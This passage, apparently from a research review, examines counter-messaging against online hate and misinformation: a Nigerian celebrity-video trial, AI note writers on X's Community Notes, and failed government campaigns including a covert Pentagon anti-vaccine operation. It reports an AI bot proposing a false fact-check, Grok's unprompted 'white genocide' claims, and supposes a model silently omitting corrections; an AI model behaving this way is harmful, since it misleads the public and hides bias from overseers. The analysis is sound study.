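In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested a message that, unlike a reply, can be sent before anyone posts something hateful. They used software to score 1.7 billion posts by Nigerian users of X, and selected people who had posted, reposted or liked at least two hateful posts about Nigerian ethnic groups. The final sample had 73,136 users. The researchers grouped people who often mentioned one another and randomly assigned half of the groups to the campaign. They then switched 18% of individuals to the other condition to study how users affected one another.

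In the 42-second video, seven Nigerian celebrities from different ethnic groups asked viewers to stop posting hate because it contributes to violence. The researchers bought advertising on X for 20 weeks, from November 2023 to April 2024. They gave X a list of accounts, but X's advertising system determined which of them saw the video. The video reached 17,650 people, or 45.8% of those assigned to the campaign, and was shown 916,278 times, an average of about 52 times per person reached.

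Hateful posts, including reposts, fell by 2.5% among everyone assigned to the campaign, compared with the control group (the intention-to-treat effect). Dividing this by 45.8%, the share of those users X reached, gives an estimated fall of 5.5% among the people reached. The table shows how the results differed between users. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

| Users assigned to the campaign | All hateful posts | Hateful posts they wrote themselves | All posts |
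|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −2.5% | −1.3% | −4.6% |
| Less hateful half | −3.2% | −0.7%* | −6.6% |
| More hateful half | −1.9%* | −2.0%* | −2.8%* |
| More active half | −4.3% | −2.6% | −7.2% |
| Less active half | −0.8%* | −0.1%* | −2.2%* |

The more hateful half showed no significant change, but this is weak evidence that the video worked only on mild offenders. The two halves' results, 1.9% and 3.2%, are close given their margins of error, and for posts that people wrote themselves, the more hateful half had the larger estimated fall. The split also doesn't separate occasional offenders from fanatics. Hate made up only about 0.5% of the median participant's posts, so the more hateful half includes many people who rarely posted any.

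### Less hate or less posting?

People in the campaign posted 4.6% less overall, so the video may not have made their remaining posts any less hateful. Hateful posts appeared to fall by less than other posts did, although that difference could be due to chance.

The way Jahani and colleagues measured the change may explain why. They added one to each person's monthly count before taking the logarithm so they could include months with no hateful posts. But adding one makes a percentage fall in a small count look smaller. The median participant had made 133 posts a month before the campaign, 0.86 of them hateful. If that person had posted 4.6% less of everything, this method would show a fall of about 4.6% in all posts but only about 2% in hateful ones. The measured fall in hateful posts was 2.5%, so the whole fall is roughly what we'd expect if people had used X a little less.

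The control group didn't get a different advertisement, so the trial can't separate the effect of the celebrities' message from the effect of seeing the same advertisement 52 times. An annoying advertisement for an unrelated product might have worked just as well. The reason for the drop in posts matters to anyone who wants to copy the campaign, though it may not matter to the people the posts target.

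There are some signs that people took in the message. People in the campaign group mentioned the celebrities alongside words such as "hate" and "violence" slightly more often than the control group did. They also had somewhat fewer posts on record from the two months before the campaign, which the researchers interpret as people deleting old posts. But the same pattern would appear if the two groups' posting had already begun to diverge before the campaign.

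In absolute terms, the effect was small. Participants had averaged 3.9 hateful posts a month, so a fall of 2.5% to 5% means one fewer post per person every five to ten months.

Jahani and colleagues report that about three quarters of the effect persisted over the four months after the campaign. They estimated how much of each person's change in posting during the campaign carried over into the later months, using people from both groups, rather than comparing the two groups after the videos stopped. Most such changes have nothing to do with the video, since someone may, for example, start a new job or lose interest in politics. The figure therefore mostly measures how long changes in posting habits last in general, and it describes the campaign only if the video's effect fades at the same rate.

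### How the effect could spread through an audience

The campaign may also have limited the spread of posts by people who never saw the video. The proposed process works like this:

1. An account outside the experiment posts something hateful.
2. Many of the people who usually repost that account are in the experiment, and chance determines how many of them are assigned to the video.
3. Those people repost less.
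4. X's ranking system treats the post as less popular and shows it to fewer people.
5. People outside the experiment see the post less often, so they repost it less too.

Jahani and colleagues tested this on 400 accounts that had received at least 37% of their reposts from participants. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the video, reposts of its hateful posts fell by 2.9% among participants and 2.1% among everyone else. The drop among everyone else could be due to chance (p = 0.075), but the number of people who stopped reposting the account's hateful posts rose significantly in both groups.

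The fourth step is an inference, because the researchers couldn't see inside X's ranking system. They tested a simpler explanation, that outsiders usually discover these posts through participants' reposts and miss them when participants stop. If that were true, the outsiders who still reposted should have been less likely to do so after a participant had reposted the same post. The researchers found no such change.

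The paper estimates that reposts of these accounts' hateful posts fell by about 53% on average, but this figure is an extrapolation. The researchers took the estimated effect of assigning one percentage point of an account's audience to the video and applied it to the whole share they had assigned. This assumes that every extra point has the same effect, starting from an audience with nobody in the campaign, and few if any of the 400 accounts can have had such an audience. The margin of error is also wide, with the fall for each point anywhere from 0.5% to 5.4%. The low end would imply a total fall of only about 10%.

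Even the 2.9% is hard to reconcile with how little the video changed people's own behaviour. Participants assigned to the video cut their hateful reposts by only 2.6%. If another 1% of an account's audience cut back that much, the account would directly lose less than a tenth of a percent of its reposts, so X's ranking system would have to magnify the loss dozens of times to produce the estimated fall. This may be possible, since popularity on social media can build on itself, but an overestimate seems at least as likely. When the researchers gave more weight to people who had reposted an account's most hateful posts, the estimated fall for each additional 1% of the audience shrank to 0.9% and could have been due to chance. On the other hand, they found no such pattern when they ran the same test on months before the campaign.

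If the indirect effect is real, even at a fraction of this size, it could also limit how far people spread a malicious agent's posts, although a swarm could replace some of the lost reposts by having its accounts repost one another. In *Smith Researcher Shows Celebrity Messages Reduce Online Hate* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026), Eaman Jahani warns that the platform's algorithm might replace one user's hateful posts with another's. The trial didn't measure what people saw in their feeds, so we can't tell from it how often that happened.

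### When AI writes the message but someone must buy the audience

The Nigerian campaign cost about $7,500 a month, or roughly $2 for each person it reached over the 20 weeks. Jahani and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point reduction in hate cost 71% less than with human moderation, but this comparison is very rough because it combines a guess at X's moderation budget for Nigeria with a whistleblower's figure for how much hate speech *Facebook* removed. Moderation also covers all of Nigeria's roughly 3 million X users, while the 2.5% fall in hate applies only to the half of the sample assigned to the video.

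Using AI to write the message would probably save little of that cost. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* cites an average budget of about $105,000 for social media campaigns about COVID-19 vaccines, and assumes a short video costs $1,000 to make. If AI made the video for free, it would save about 1% of that budget. The defender would still have to pay to show it to people, often many times. *A Social Media Campaign to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* describes a campaign on Meta's platforms that showed its advertisements 58 million times to reach an estimated 1.9 million people, or about 31 times each. That estimate assumes the 245 advertising campaigns within the larger campaign reached the same people, so the larger campaign may have reached more people less often.

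Still, a defender who can pay can reach a very large audience. Chen and colleagues cite a YouTube estimate that a month of unskippable advertisements would reach 42 million people. The price was $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings in Google's data, but campaign professionals told the researchers they had paid about $50 for the same number during the 2024 US elections. Prices tend to rise as an election approaches, when a defender is also likely to need the advertisements most.

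AI could help more by making each showing of a video more effective. Jahani suggests using it to identify where tensions are rising, adapt messages to local languages and cultures, and test which messengers and wording work best. If testing produced a message that was twice as effective, the same advertising budget would do twice as much good, a far larger gain than from producing the video for free.

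But a better script may not be enough. Jahani wants trusted people from different ethnic, regional and religious groups to deliver these messages, and warns that a seemingly partisan appeal could cause a backlash, as some government campaigns have. The Nigerian trial didn't test a version without celebrities, so nobody knows how much they contributed or whether a presenter labelled as AI could replace them.

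## AI fact-checkers on X's Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, attaches a correction to the post itself, so anyone who later sees the post also sees the correction. This avoids the problems faced by the volunteers in Germany, who had to find hateful tweets and answer them one by one, and the researchers in Nigeria, who had to pay for every showing of their video.

Twitter started testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate those notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta and TikTok have since built their own versions. In September 2025, X began to let AI systems write notes, but not rate them.

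These AI writers are fairly close to the counter-agents that Schroeder and colleagues would accept, because raters see a label saying that an AI wrote the note, and people decide whether the public sees it. But Schroeder and colleagues also wanted human voices to outnumber the agents, and on Community Notes human voices no longer outnumber the agents by much.

### From a rumour to a note

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the system. Miller, Baxter and their colleagues all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs X and makes the chatbot Grok. They also built the Community Writer, the biggest of the AI writers, and froze its design for four weeks in June 2026 to measure it.

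Suppose the Oak Street rumour starts with a post on X. The post would go through these steps:

1. A reader presses a button to request a note, or replies to ask Grok whether the post is true. One such question can put the post in the largest of four feeds that X offers to AI writers, which gets about 24,000 posts a day. If more readers request a note, the post also enters the smaller feeds.
2. The Community Writer estimates whether a note on this post could win approval, based on the post's content, its author's history and how many people are engaging with it. It drops 83% of the posts in the largest feed at this point.
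3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and either draft notes or decline to. One is a standard model, and the company trained the other on data about which notes people had found helpful.
4. Other models check the drafts. One looks for mistakes that sank earlier notes. Another compares screenshots of the post and the sources, so that a note can't call a photo old unless the source has the same photo.
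5. The bot submits a note, and contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Every minute the bot checks the ratings, and it deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.
6. If enough people on both sides approve, X shows the note under the post.

In June 2026, the Community Writer considered about 117,000 posts from the largest feed and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. Raters approved notes on 946 posts, about 0.8% of those considered.

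The Oak Street rumour might well drop out at the second step. In practice a note needs at least ten ratings, and a post that only one neighbourhood sees may never attract that many raters. The bot skips such posts to avoid wasting volunteers' time. That's sensible for the platform as a whole, but it leaves out small, local falsehoods that could still do a lot of damage.

Outside developers can run AI writers too. A new bot must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, mostly for working links, abusive language and opinion. After that, its daily quota depends on how well raters receive its notes, with a maximum of 500. By the time of the paper, 65 accounts had started this process, 32 had submitted notes for rating, and 19 were still active.

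### Why one-sided support fails

With a simple majority vote, whichever political side had more raters could decide what everyone sees. X instead uses a formula that tries to explain each rating:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)*

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. A computer finds the values that best fit the whole history of ratings, so people who tend to rate notes the same way end up with similar viewpoints. The system has no data on raters' politics, but these viewpoints follow politics closely, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. To appear in public, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

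Imagine 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of −1 and the other twenty have +1. The overall mean is 0.2, and everyone is equally lenient, so leniency is 0. Each note gets 80 "helpful" ratings and 20 "not helpful" ones.

| | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Note helpfulness | Note viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
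| Note B | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.3 | −0.5 | No |

Note A's average rating is 0.8 on both sides, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Note B's average rating is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which the formula can produce only with a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of −0.5 (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0). Both notes have 80% approval, but Note B fails because only raters on the left support it.

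The real calculation also pulls every score towards zero, which hurts notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that this is like starting each note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If raters received Note A equally well from the start, it would score only 0.21 after five ratings and would pass 0.40 at the eighteenth. This stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that had met every requirement except the helpfulness score, Laprevotte found that about a third would have passed if they had kept getting ratings like the ones they already had.

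The formula measures whether raters agree on a note, not whether the note is true. A correct note about a flooded school should do well because neither side has much reason to reject it. If the rumour were that the election office rigs its counts, people on one side might vote down every correction, and the corrections would stay hidden however good their sources were.

### How much the AI writers add

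In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI proposals and 30% had only human ones. The total number of notes published each day by people and AI rose by 86% in the year after X began allowing AI writers.

X is reporting on its own product here, but it releases the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check much of what it reports. Indicator, a publication about online deception, did its own count and found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, which is close to X's figure for June.

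AI notes have mostly added to human ones, as Miller and colleagues describe, but they have probably replaced some too. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of published notes in September 2026, everyone else, including other bots, was publishing about 11% fewer notes a day than human writers alone had a year earlier. Some of that drop may have happened without AI notes, since the number of active human writers was already shrinking in 2025.

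They also suggest that when a post has only AI proposals, human contributors saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That is likely true for some posts. But on others, perhaps no volunteer would have written a note, or someone would have if the bot hadn't written one first. The data can't distinguish between these cases, and the AI's note is a clear gain only on posts that would otherwise have had none.

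### Whether AI notes are better than human ones

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. It used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X published 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes.

However, the AI notes had usually started late, because AI writers could then see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they noticed a problem. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and having few ratings holds down a note's score.

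Li and Bakker therefore also compared the individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters did much the same. Among right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01. Since a note needs support from both sides, the average probably overstates how much the better ratings help AI notes.

They also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored only slightly higher, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two notes got the same rating 71% of the time.

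A larger study seems to show a much bigger advantage for AI. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report for the free-market R Street Institute, covers the first seven months of AI note-writing, when 24 AI accounts produced 31,464 notes. X published 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict of helpful or not helpful, 88.8% of the AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones.

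These figures are hard to interpret because the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that readers have asked about, while people can write notes on anything, including cryptocurrency spam that hardly anyone sees. On the posts that Li and Bakker's bot chose, human notes also had a publication rate of 18%. The choice of posts could therefore explain most of the gap in publication rates, but whether it could explain the gap in verdicts is less clear.

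In both studies, raters said more often of AI notes than of human ones that the post didn't need a note. In R Street's data, about half of the unfavourable ratings of AI notes included this complaint. One bot correctly identified where a cartoon character came from, but the post was a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours in seven months reading AI notes they considered unnecessary. These notes resemble the AI wardens' false alarms, except that most of the burden falls on the raters and the public never sees the notes.

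Human raters also stop some plain errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one AI note that dated an event to after Donald Trump's presidency had ended and another that called him a private citizen, although he was in office again. Raters approved neither. But even an unpublished note can spread a false claim. In October 2025, a bot proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, when the clip was in fact genuine. X never published the note, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz posted the false claim and later deleted it, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. A benevolent agent had produced a false rumour that was more credible because it looked like a fact-check.

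It might seem better to have people and AI write notes together. X has offered this since February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), the suggestions did improve the notes. Yet only 1.8% of these joint notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The median joint note had just five raters. Most people who had rated the first version didn't come back for the second, so each revision had to start collecting ratings again. (Counting every revision as a separate note also makes the 1.8% look worse than it would as a share of posts.)

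### The wait for human raters

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that people on X posted the first fact-checking reply to the median misleading post within about six minutes, while the first proposed note took 9.7 hours. A reply needs no approval, but it is one of many under the post, and it may be wrong.

AI writers help notes get proposed sooner. When the Community Writer and somebody else both wrote notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding notes that their writers later deleted. But people must then rate the note, and AI does not speed up that step. R Street found that the median wait for a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

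Two studies measured how long notes on health posts take to write and rate. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), the median time was 10.4 hours for someone to write a note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. In *Better with Experience* (2026), writing took 6.1 to 7.1 hours, depending on whether the post had pictures or video, but rating still took 6.4 to 7.3 hours. The samples differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI made writing faster, but it does suggest that rating now takes at least as long as writing.

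Delays in older data are considerably longer. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and notes have historically appeared after a post has received about 80% of its engagement. The 26 hours may instead be counted from when someone wrote the note, because studies that clearly counted from the post found longer averages. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that the first helpful note appeared 65.7 hours after the post on average. A few very late notes raised that average, and the median was 15.3 hours.

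There seems to be no published figure for the total delay between a post and its note since AI writers took over so much of the work, but it can be roughly estimated. In June 2026, the median post in the largest feed was about three hours old. R Street found that the median wait for a verdict had fallen to about five hours by early 2026, from 7.5 the previous autumn. If a bot writes its note immediately, a typical successful note would appear about eight hours after the post, roughly half the old median. That would still be late, because an average post with a note gets half of its first 36 hours' reposts in a little over six hours.

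If the Oak Street rumour appeared at 3 p.m. on the day before the election, a note might arrive at 11 p.m. The note would help anyone who checked X over breakfast, but not those who read the rumour at dinner and didn't look at it again.

To get notes out faster, Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the ratings behind it are stronger than those behind several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 real notes, this rule added about 36,000 published notes, which a broad group of raters judged to be as good as those published only by X's system. But for notes that both systems published, the median time saved was less than an hour. R Street suggests having AI raters, trained to represent different political views, do the first round of sorting. This could save much more time, but each AI rating weakens the main safeguard against AI writers, which is that people decide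 which notes are published.

### What a note does to a post

Once a note does appear, people share the post much less. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) matched posts that had a visible note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, and found that notes reduced later reposts by 62%. Users also deleted 17.3% of the posts with visible notes, compared with 9.8% of the others. The AI replies to hateful posts in Germany had not made users more likely to delete their posts.

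Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used a different method to study 6,757 posts with notes from the spring of 2023. For each one, they combined several posts without a visible note so that their combined pattern of views, likes and reposts closely matched that of the noted post until its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from any difference after that.

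| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Neither study was a randomised experiment, and raters may approve notes more readily on posts that people were about to stop sharing anyway. But two quite different methods gave similar results, and Slaughter and colleagues found no effect when they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier.

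The two columns differ so much because about three quarters of the reposts came before the note. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%. Those that took between 12 and 23 hours cut them by 12.3%, and those that took more than 47 hours had practically no effect. Very late notes were even followed by 13.6% *more* new views than expected, perhaps because they drew attention to posts that people had forgotten. (These comparisons are exploratory, since posts with fast notes may differ in other ways.)

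Views fell much less than reposts, so most people who would have seen a post still saw it. Based on the averages that Slaughter and colleagues report, a little over a third of the views of these posts came after the note appeared. That is good reach compared with the 1% of people who accepted a paid invitation to talk to a political chatbot. But it only applies to posts that got a visible note, and any estimate of the overall offset must also include the false posts that never get one.

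As with the likes in the Polish trial, a drop in reposts doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people believe the post. But an internal analysis at X found that people agreed less with misleading posts when they saw a note. Reducing reposts also helps even if beliefs don't change, because fewer people then see the post. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes particularly shortened long chains of reposts, which carry a post to people who don't follow its author.

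### Voting a correction down

Most notes never appear, so an attacker who wants to keep a correction hidden starts with an advantage. The attacker only has to keep the note from winning agreement among raters.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on ratings from 10,750 simulated raters. Some of these raters behaved normally except that they voted down good notes with a particular political slant. When these bad raters made up about 20% of the total, none of the notes they targeted were published, while notes with the opposite slant did as well as before. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress nine out of ten targeted notes.

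X's system tries to filter out such people by ignoring raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This works while there are few of them. Once there are enough to change the verdicts, their ratings start to match those verdicts, and the system no longer filters them out.

These were simulated people, and the real system has additional checks that the company keeps changing. The real data that Truong and colleagues used included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% to 20% would mean roughly 58,000 to 231,000 accounts. An attacker may need far fewer, because real attackers can choose which notes to rate, while the simulation assigned notes to raters at random. If a note has only 22 ratings, five hostile accounts are more than a fifth of its raters. Nobody seems to have tested how well the current system withstands such a concentrated attack.

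A malicious swarm would be suited to this because its accounts could rate notes sensibly for months to build a reputation, then vote together on the few that matter. Laprevotte also cites work showing that accounts can push a note *up* by pretending to belong to opposite sides and then agreeing. Meta, whose version publishes about 6% of notes, has decided not to expand its trial to more countries because it considers the system too slow and too easy to manipulate.

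### Half the notes from a few bots

Indicator described the eight AI contributors that wrote half of the visible notes as anonymous bots run by a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. A paper by Miller and colleagues, published four months later, suggests that note writing is even more concentrated. The Community Writer runs several accounts and alone wrote 52% of published notes in June, so some of the eight were probably the company's own.

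X has published the bot's code and prompts, and people vote on its notes as they do on everyone else's. These are real protections, but Community Notes was supposed to shift fact-checking away from the platform, and the platform's owner now writes more of the visible notes than everyone else combined.

Human volunteers may also be losing interest. An earlier article in Indicator reported that 63% of writers who joined in early 2023 were still active six months later, but only 44% of those who joined in late 2024. Having a first note published made people about 5% more likely to write another. AI writers could make this worse by competing for limited ratings, which would leave more human notes unpublished. The evidence so far is mixed. R Street found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, though its data ends in March 2026, before AI writers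 accounted for half of published notes.

Losing these people would matter because they cover things that AI does badly. Li and Bakker found that their bot had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and people can more easily understand local events that no newspaper has reported yet, or jokes. AI notes also rely on sources produced by people, most often news agencies and fact-checking sites. The 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) saw AI note writers as a help but not a replacement.

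The system also relies heavily on one family of models. Grok writes the Community Writer's notes, checks many of them, and drafts the joint notes. Li and Bakker's independent bot also used Grok for its research, and 2.6% of the human notes they studied linked to Grok's answers. A fault in Grok could therefore affect many notes at once, including some from writers who appear to be independent. Grok's unprompted claims about "white genocide" in May 2025 showed that such a fault can appear suddenly and affect conversations on any topic.

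Human raters would probably have stopped those claims from appearing as notes, since they were off the subject and politically divisive. Raters offer much less protection against omissions. The Community Writer can decline to write about a post, and its filters discard most of its drafts, but raters see only the notes it submits. If a future version of Grok avoided correcting one politician or one country, raters would have no bad note to vote down. Someone would have to notice the missing corrections and write them.

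## Public counter-campaigns that failed or backfired

Community Notes seem to slow the spread of the posts they appear on. Governments have run much larger counter-campaigns with weaker results, and some of those may have made matters worse. People ran nearly all of them without AI, but a benevolent agent could repeat most of their mistakes faster. This section counts a campaign that nobody noticed as a failure, but not as one that backfired.

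### A billion dollars of anti-drug advertising

Between 1998 and 2004, the US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which aimed to keep people aged 9 to 18 from trying illegal drugs and to get occasional users to stop. According to *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009), more than 94% of young people came across anti-drug messages at least once a month, and the typical young person saw two or three advertisements a week.

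Congress had ordered an evaluation. Interviewers questioned 8,117 young people at home and went back three times, the last in 2004. The participants watched recent advertisements on a laptop and reported how often they had seen each one. Later rounds sometimes included an advertisement that had never aired, to check the participants' memories, according to the official final report, *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006).

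The main analysis covered young people who hadn't yet used marijuana. Those who recalled more advertisements were no more opposed to the drug than those who recalled few, and by the next interview they were slightly less opposed. Of those who had seen fewer than 4 advertisements a month, 82.3% later said they would definitely not use marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more. Between the last two rounds of interviews, those who had seen more advertisements were also slightly more likely to start using it. The US government's auditors, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, noted that this link held over the whole campaign for some subgroups, including girls.

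The study was not randomised, and almost everyone saw the advertisements, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Teenagers who are already curious about drugs may also be quicker to notice messages about them. The researchers adjusted for earlier attitudes and many other differences, but they still call the evidence of harm tentative. The evidence that the campaign did not help young people is firmer.

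Hornik and Jacobsohn suspect that teenagers had already heard the message at school and at home, and the campaign added only about a minute a week. The harm is harder to explain, but their best guess is that constant advertising against drugs made drug use look common. Orwin and colleagues found some support for this: heavier exposure had unfavourable delayed effects on young people's beliefs about other kids' marijuana use.

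Because early results were bad, the campaign switched in October 2002 to warnings about the consequences of marijuana, aimed at 14- to 16-year-olds, and began testing every television advertisement before airing it. The evaluators still found no benefit. Past-month marijuana use fell between 2002 and 2004, and without the survey the campaign could easily have claimed credit, but no evidence linked the fall to the advertisements.

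Mass advertising to teenagers can work. A later anti-smoking campaign, The Real Cost, reached about nine in ten young people, and *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that it kept 348,398 of them from starting between 2014 and 2016. That estimate also rests on a statistical association. Both The Real Cost and the redirected drug campaign tested their messages in advance and stressed harmful effects, so neither practice explains why only one seems to have worked.

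### Arguing with jihadists on Twitter

In December 2013, the US State Department launched an English-language campaign called "Think Again Turn Away". Its digital outreach team posted on Twitter, Tumblr and YouTube about groups such as ISIS, al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, as Carroll (2014) reported in *The State Department Is Fighting With ISIL on Twitter*. Many of its tweets were unflattering news about these groups. The team also replied directly to jihadists, hoping that undecided Muslims among their readers would follow the exchange.

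Rita Katz, who runs a group that tracks jihadists online, describes some of these exchanges in *The State Department's Twitter War With ISIS Is Embarrassing*. In one, an ISIS supporter posted photographs of prisoners whom American soldiers had tortured at Abu Ghraib. The State Department replied that the US punishes misconduct while ISIS rewards it, and added pictures of soldiers with happy children. More than a dozen hostile tweets followed. In another, the department's account told an official of al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, that the leader of ISIS wore a Rolex. The official was already fighting ISIS and had 18,000 followers, while the State Department's account had 7,300.

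Katz argues that the State Department gave jihadists legitimacy and a stage by arguing with them. This is plausible, since a reply from the US government is valuable to an obscure account. But Katz was writing an opinion piece and didn't measure who saw the exchanges or what they thought afterwards. An expert quoted in VICE's *The Islamic State, Hungarian Porn* thought the two sides were mostly talking to separate audiences. If so, the State Department gave jihadists little publicity, but it also missed the people it was hoping to win over. The campaign looks like a failure on either account, but it backfired only if Katz is right, and nobody seems to have collected the data that would settle this.

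Some of the content may have been a mistake too. A State Department video sarcastically invited viewers to come to ISIS territory and learn useful skills such as blowing up mosques. Katz pointed out that ISIS used the same kind of gruesome footage to recruit. *EEG distinguishes heroic narratives in ISIS online video propaganda* suggests that some people are looking for glory and power, and a film about how ruthless ISIS is may only confirm that it offers both. This is an inference from recordings of brain activity, and the researchers didn't test any counter-messages. MERIP's *Think Again, Turn Away from Lousy Public Diplomacy* (2015) argues that the account fed the belief that America was at war with Islam, because it treated ISIS, Boko Haram and several other groups as one enemy when all they had in common was Muslim radicalism.

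### Secret accounts with hardly any audience

A government whose name puts people off can try hiding its involvement. In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta removed networks of fake accounts that had spent almost five years promoting the US and its allies in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Middle East. The accounts posed as local people and independent news outlets, one of which promised to debunk myths and share "absolute facts". Some accounts also posted against extremism.

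Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) shows that the covert accounts got little attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. Two videos on Facebook, however, each got hundreds of thousands of views. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other was a television clip about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

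A few readers may still have changed their minds, and there is no sign of a backfire. The operators reached very few people, partly because their work was poor. They used computer-generated faces and clumsy, word-for-word Russian translations, and three of the four groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute.

Current AI would fix all of that cheaply, making such accounts harder to catch. They might still not attract an audience, because better Russian doesn't give anyone a reason to follow an unknown news page. The covert bots on r/changemyview had an easier task because they replied to people who had asked for counterarguments.

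### A defender that spread the harm

Some of those accounts belonged to the US military, and a few had spread anti-vaccine propaganda, which was much worse than posting unread articles. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes how this began as a defence. In March 2020, Chinese officials claimed without evidence that an American service member might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. China was also gaining goodwill by sending masks and promising vaccines to poorer countries, and US commanders wanted to retaliate.

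The military went beyond rebutting the claim about Wuhan and attacked China's medical aid. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation in the Philippines. Their operators posed as Filipinos and told people not to trust Chinese masks, tests or vaccines. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military used other accounts to claim that the vaccines contained pork gelatin, which would make them forbidden to many Muslims. Sinovac says its vaccine contained none. That vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year from March 2021.

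Nobody knows how much damage this did. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated. An earlier scare about a dengue vaccine had already made many people wary, so the low figure can't be attributed to the Pentagon.

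The checks that should have stopped the campaign mostly failed. At least six senior State Department officials objected, but a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass them. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had easily spotted the accounts. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some posts continued afterward. One officer told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective".

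The people in charge correctly believed they were answering a hostile propaganda campaign, but their response exposed Filipinos deciding whether to get vaccinated to falsehoods from two governments instead of one. LeCun's argument that good people will have the stronger AI rests on the assumption that they will use it to do good. Schroeder and colleagues worried that governments would misuse defensive agents, and here a government misused a counter-campaign run with ordinary fake accounts. The Pentagon has since tightened its rules, and commanders must again work closely with US diplomats. It also awarded the contractor behind the campaign a new $493 million deal for covert influence work.

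### Nine messages about ISIS

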